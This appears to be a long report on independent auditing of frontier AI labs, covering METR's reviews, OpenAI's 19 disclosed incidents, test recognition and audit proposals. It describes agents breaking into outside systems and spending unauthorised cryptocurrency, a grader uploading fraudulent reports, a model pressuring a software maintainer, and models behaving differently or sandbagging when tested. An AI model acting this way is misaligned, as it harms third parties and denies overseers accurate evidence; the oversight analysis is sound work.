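The terms of publication were better for METR than in October. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether it mattered to the findings. Anthropic redacted heavily, which stopped METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details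 were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. Any company might give the first reason, but the second is particular to AI and harder to dismiss, because publishing evidence of the danger could increase it.

Preparing for an outside reviewer can also turn up problems before the reviewer has looked at anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations' systems. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering records to share with METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then ran a first scan over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious (Anthropic, *An alignment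 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is probably the clearest case so far of outside review exposing something about AI that the developer had overlooked, although it happened by accident.

### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large models on whether they publish each of 100 kinds of information. In the 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people used their models.

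The drop exaggerates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers revised their questions and added companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. A high score shows only that a company has published something on a topic, so a company that published weak safety tests could outscore one that ran good tests and kept them private.

Others have tried to grade the content of companies' safety plans. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) describes ratings by two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI. Anthropic came first in both, with a C+ and 35 out of 100. These grades depend heavily on the graders' own views of what a good plan contains, since no regulator has defined what it should contain.

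### OpenAI's 19 cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it weeks later. More incidents became public over the summer, several of them revealed by people outside OpenAI. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters story that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that OpenAI officials knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

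As in New York, a company decides for itself whether an event has to be disclosed. OpenAI responded on 16 September with a framework for reporting misconduct by its models. It covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between systems, at any stage from development to public use. A case can qualify without having hurt anyone, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). The framework is much broader than the state laws, which mostly require reports only after serious harm.

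Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, and technical staff decide whether to publish it. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* welcomed OpenAI's disclosure framework but noted that it was "internal and voluntary". OpenAI can narrow or drop it at any time.

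*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September, at least 67 days later.

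A reporting deadline like the one in New York and Illinois does not help much with such delays, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI had records of these events, since it could reconstruct them afterwards, but for months nobody had identified the relevant ones.

The Australian government also had to wait to learn of a breach that affected it. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI's page includes a June case, which the company rated critical, of a model getting past a government website's access controls and downloading 24 years of data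 on hospital beds. OpenAI did not name the website. Publishing a case without that detail may teach other developers something, but it does little for the organisation that owns the data.

OpenAI's 19 cases do not show how often its models misbehave. The company says they are individual examples, and its first set was not a full list of the cases it knew about. The count could easily rise even as safety improves, because OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic. OSHA's fines for poor record-keeping similarly made recorded injuries jump. Anthropic's search is more informative about frequency because the company reported how many transcripts it searched as well as how many incidents it found.

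The disclosures were still more than publicity, because they embarrassed the company and included faults in its own checks. In the hospital case, an automated grader did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In another case, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Without the disclosures, outsiders would probably never have learned about either fault.

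### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what an outside evaluator learns comes from the company's employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, which reported both sides, OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

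The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has to protect secrets such as the details of unreleased models, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Without knowing what the three shared and what they were allowed to share, an outsider cannot judge whether OpenAI was right to fire them.

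Regardless of who was right, other researchers who are unsure what they can disclose may now tell METR less than the rules allow. Illinois's whistleblower protection does not clearly cover conversations with a private evaluator.

In the same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and said that the companies were not nearly careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's argument that specific rules and new laws will not be enough without a change of culture. The NRC came to a similar view after Davis-Besse, but it had inspectors at the plants who could check on safety culture.

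### When a model recognises the test

AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which is a problem for auditors that reactor inspectors do not face. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do this, but a model can do it without anyone at its developer intending it.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share r of an auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of

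r × 1% + (1 − r) × 10%

When a model recognises 60% of the tests, the measured rate of misconduct is 4.6%. If a newer model recognises 90% of them and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The auditor would report that misconduct had fallen by more than half, although the newer model would be just as dangerous in use.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a test with internet access in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario with other models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks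 could therefore reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic itself thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In its October review, METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason is weaker if a model can hide its abilities.

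Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help an auditor decide which of two models behaves better, even when it gives the wrong rate of misconduct for both. But if a safety standard sets a maximum rate, the auditor needs an accurate rate to check whether a model meets it.

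Models can also mistake reality for a test. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to real systems. The models' confusion may explain some of what happened, but the British institute's replay suggests that it doesn't fully explain such conduct. When researchers told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

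## Which conditions for effective inspection AI meets

Regulators caught Volkswagen's test-detecting cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. This worked because the cars' software checked for signs of a laboratory, and a real road had none. A method's success in another industry supports a prediction about AI only if the conditions that made it work there also hold for AI. The Volkswagen case alone is therefore not enough to show that a similar remedy would work for AI models that recognise an auditor's tests.

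It is also easy to choose a comparison that suits a conclusion. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a model. The first TÜV began as an association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. But another TÜV body visited the implant maker PIP eight times without finding out what was in its implants. Unlike the inspectors at PIP, the boiler inspectors examined the product itself, could see its faults, and worked for an association that would lose money if they missed one, because it insured the boilers.

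It is therefore more useful to ask which causes made inspection work and whether AI has them. The evidence from other industries suggests six.

### A standard that somebody can measure

Few rules for AI are as easy to measure as the limits in a wastewater permit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers, observes that existing laws generally require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about what the policy must achieve. The Illinois auditor will therefore mostly check a developer's conduct against its own policy.

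Even a government that wanted to set a limit would have trouble measuring compliance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want notoriously difficult to build. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model.

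Some parts of a developer's work are much easier to check than others, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, who can copy a model's weights and who has the authority to stop a release. For the parts that are harder to check, Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal that governments set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets limits of this kind for workplaces, but it can count deaths to estimate the risk. Nobody can yet estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to enforce a numerical limit, so for now AI standards will have to deal mostly with procedures.

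### A product that stays the same after approval

An aircraft maker has to certify every change to a design, so a certificate stays informative for years. An AI developer can change a system's standing instructions, safety filters or access to tools in an afternoon without touching the model underneath. Suppose that changes big enough to matter happen at random, once a month on average. The chance that an audited system has had no such change after t months is

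e^(−t)

which is 37% after one month and 5% after three.

Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that lapse when any condition changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters like governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. But nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

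AI has an advantage over reactors because two copies of a model's weights can be identical, whereas two reactors built to the same design have different welds. An auditor with enough access can confirm that the copies match, but this check would not reveal a new instruction to the model or a weaker filter. According to Brundage and colleagues, there has been little research on whether outsiders could reliably detect such changes.

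### Measurements the company cannot shape

Gujarat's backchecks and the satellite readings of American air pollution worked because the polluters did not control them. Most outside evaluators of AI have only the access of an ordinary user, and developers who offer more can strongly influence what evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

The model being inspected can also affect the result. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder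 to spot.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Developers' logs of real use make this possible. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reading random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both logs, to learn how a model usually behaves, and tests, to see how it behaves in situations that have not yet come up.

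Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer cannot see the test questions, to keep it from shaping the tests. Auditors could also plant marked data in their tests to find out later whether the developer had trained on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

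Auditors can also copy and rerun a model, which they cannot do with a reactor. They can run thousands of copies at once, repeat a scenario with one detail changed and log every step. By the 3/n rule, a million runs without a failure would put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

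### Frequent small failures to learn from

AI meets this condition better than most of the others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, was large enough for Brundage and colleagues to check their list of risks against its latest 300 entries. Developers' own logs hold far more, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts showed.

Those logs also let investigators rerun an event with one fact changed, which crash investigators cannot do. The UK institute did this after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. A developer can then, within days, correct a fault in every copy of a model it hosts. But until it does, every copy has the same fault, whereas a bad weld affects only one reactor.

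AI lacks an independent body to collect and investigate these failures. Aviation has NASA's confidential reporting system and the NTSB, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves which incidents to disclose. Governments could set up similar bodies for AI, which would help most with failures that share a cause with larger ones. When an agent exceeds its permissions on a minor coding task, investigators learn that agents running more important systems might do the same, but they learn little about whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

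### Competent and independent inspectors

The NRC can recruit from a profession that has run reactors for decades, but AI auditing has no comparable pool. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. Many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

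Independence is also difficult because AI auditors have so few potential clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. To keep every client within 15%, a firm needs at least seven. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. Even a firm that audited all six, but no one else, would get more than 15% of its fees from at least one of them.

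Some AI evaluators have said they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the state's new laws on AI auditors (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The Gujarat experiment supports this idea, but it tested a common fund only together with other reforms, so a fund alone might do much less.

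Amodei has offered evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Chiodo told Krywko that such auditors would make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants already work this way and notice things that a visitor would miss, but one at Davis-Besse assumed that the owner would clean the reactor lid. Embedded auditors would at least need colleagues elsewhere to recheck their work.

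### Consequences for a bad finding

The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator was willing to close plants like them. In AI, only the European Commission has a comparable power, because it can order a developer to withdraw a model. Illinois can impose only small fines, and the Accord has no penalties.

Customers and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and to settle whether ordinary insurance policies cover harm from AI, which some insurers have begun to exclude. A business that had to bear the loss itself, or pay more to insure an unaudited model, would have a reason to prefer an audited one. This would put little pressure on a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which gives low priority to selling to outside customers.

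A company might also try to avoid a bad finding by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should then treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records without a good reason. Buyers in Grossman's theory treat a seller's silence the same way.

### Auditing the company as well as its models

Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and 47 co-authors propose audits in which outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms that develop through people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Transluce, and would probably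 get more work if governments adopted the plan.

They want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading about the rest of the company. The public model may be well controlled while staff use a more capable internal version with broader permissions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may help with it when other software breaks the job into harmless-looking steps. A company may also protect its public service but leave its research computers exposed, and a thief who copied the model's weights from them could run it without the company's safeguards.

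Auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 10^27 operations in a year, and its records account for 85% of them. The other 1.5 × 10^26 operations would be enough to train a secret model above the threshold in the three American state laws. Governance includes who can delay a release and whether staff follow the written policy. Chiodo considers interviews essential for checking this, because even a million documents are useless to an auditor who has nobody to ask about them.

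For a thorough audit, the company would have to provide internal risk assessments, records of decisions, and versions of its models with the safeguards removed. To protect secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or each see only part of the sensitive material. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it was fair. That statement would address a problem METR found in October, when Anthropic's public report made its monitoring look better than the withheld examples did.

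The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The proposal's costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What it could establish | What it could miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system shows no dangerous abilities under standard tests, and no glaring gap separates policy from documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already |
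| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests are reproducible, and staff followed its policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | No large undisclosed training runs, and most corner-cutting comes to light | Collusion, compromised monitoring equipment or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
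| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Compliance even if the company is determined to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. Level 3 would require full access to every model, continuous monitoring and payment from someone other than the company. Level 4 borrows from arms control, with tamper-evident records, short-notice visits and rewards for whistleblowers. The authors think level 4 might eventually be needed to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

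Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's early review of Anthropic's report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. METR's later 11-week review had some features of level 2, such as internal data and staff interviews, but covered only one kind of risk.

Stating what an audit could not have found is useful, and few audits in other industries do it. The table's first two levels assume that the company is not deceiving the auditor, but at Davis-Besse, Boeing, PIP and Volkswagen, somebody gave inspectors or auditors false or incomplete information. A level 2 audit might catch careless mistakes like those at Davis-Besse, but it would probably miss a determined fraud.

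### Who should do the auditing

Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors, with governments setting the rules and punishing negligent audits. Others want public bodies to audit the most critical systems themselves. A company can't shut out a public inspector who reports bad news if that inspector has a legal right of entry. Officials can also see classified information about weapons that a private firm may not be allowed to see. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have already found problems in unreleased models that developers then fixed.

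Brundage and colleagues reply that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that giving one institution so much power over AI is risky. Staffing is less of a problem if officials examine only a handful of systems, though the NRC's recent loss of staff shows how quickly a public inspectorate can shrink. Brundage and colleagues still expect level 4 to need government involvement. Public inspection therefore seems most suitable for the few systems where a mistake would be worst, provided officials have the legal power to examine them.

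An audit standards board would check the quality of audits done by private firms. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of listed companies after the accounting scandal at Enron, which had also paid its auditor millions in consulting fees. A similar board for AI could license auditors, repeat a sample of their audits and revoke the licences of those who were careless. The repeated audits would provide the backchecks that Illinois's law lacks. Brundage and colleagues support the idea and want many of the board's members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

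California has started overseeing AI auditors, with one law on standards for organisations that verify AI and another that creates a register of evaluators. But an oversight board can't make auditors accurate if nobody knows how to measure what they are checking. Financial auditors also still had conflicts of interest after Congress created a board to oversee them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes an arrangement in which developers select their own assessors. This has practical advantages, because a developer knows where it needs help, can find a specialist quickly, and may show more to an assessor it trusts. Many companies already hire outsiders to break into their computers, and these testers work closely with the client while still attacking its systems seriously. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an assessor chosen by the company can also be critical.

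Letting a company choose its own assessor works well when the company wants to find its own faults. It is much less convincing as proof to outsiders, because a company that wants reassurance can choose a lenient assessor. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter proposing a partial remedy, in which developers would admit several evaluation groups, give them all the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full control over what they write.

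### The case against relying on audits

Some sceptics think it is too early for binding standards. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as tests move from single models to groups of agents. If lawmakers turn today's tests into legal requirements, developers will design models to pass them, and the tests may be out of date within months. Reuel also co-wrote the Brundage proposal, so it is possible to doubt the science and still support audits.

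Brundage and colleagues answer that the law should set the goals of an audit and let a standards body keep updating the methods. They admit that flexible rules make it easier for companies to shop for a favourable opinion. The sceptics are persuasive about numerical pass marks, but much less so about access and record-keeping, which auditors will need whatever tests they use.

Audits could also make people feel safer than they are. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and cites New York City's law on hiring software as an example of rules too narrow to change much. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote it, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies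 will test models for show, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

The assurance levels are meant to reduce this danger by making auditors explain how much confidence their findings deserve. That should help insurers and regulators, but many people will hear only that a company passed. False assurance would do the most damage if passing an audit protected a company from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

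Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic about two hours of revenue at its 2025 rate. The expense would be a greater burden for smaller developers. Expert time is scarce everywhere, and an expert who spends months on an audit can't use that time for safety research.

Siegel-Singh, who supports audits, compares the danger of capture to the bond-ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. A common fund and a standards board would make it harder for AI companies to shop for favorable audits, but both would need protection from the industry's influence.

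In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on making every model safe or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say that it "must become central". Resilience could include hospitals that keep working during a cyberattack, or laboratories that screen orders for dangerous DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also argued for building society's ability to adapt, as well as controlling how companies develop and release AI.

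Their argument is strongest where audits cannot reach. The Brundage proposal focuses on models whose weights are not public, and its authors acknowledge that China produces many frontier systems but has little independent assessment. Suppose that audited companies account for 60% of the risk of a serious AI-assisted attack, and that audits reduce their share by 30%. The total risk falls by 18%. If better defences cut the damage from any attack by 30%, wherever the model came from, the expected harm falls by 30%. Doing both reduces it by

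1 − (0.82 × 0.70) ≈ 43%

These numbers are invented, and other numbers could favour audits, but they show why a defence that works against every model can be worth more than one that works against only some.

Supporters of audits can reply that defenders need to know what to prepare for. A hospital or power company has little idea what an unreleased model can do, and an auditor with access could warn it months in advance. Better defences also take years to build, and some harms may be too large for any society to absorb. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that a warning is useless to a hospital without the money or staff to act on it.

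The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Bommasani is an author of both works, and *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supported independent auditing and transparency from developers. They disagree mainly about whether additional money and experts should go to audits or to resilience. Spending on audits will also make society more resilient if auditors share their findings with hospitals, software maintainers and public health agencies.
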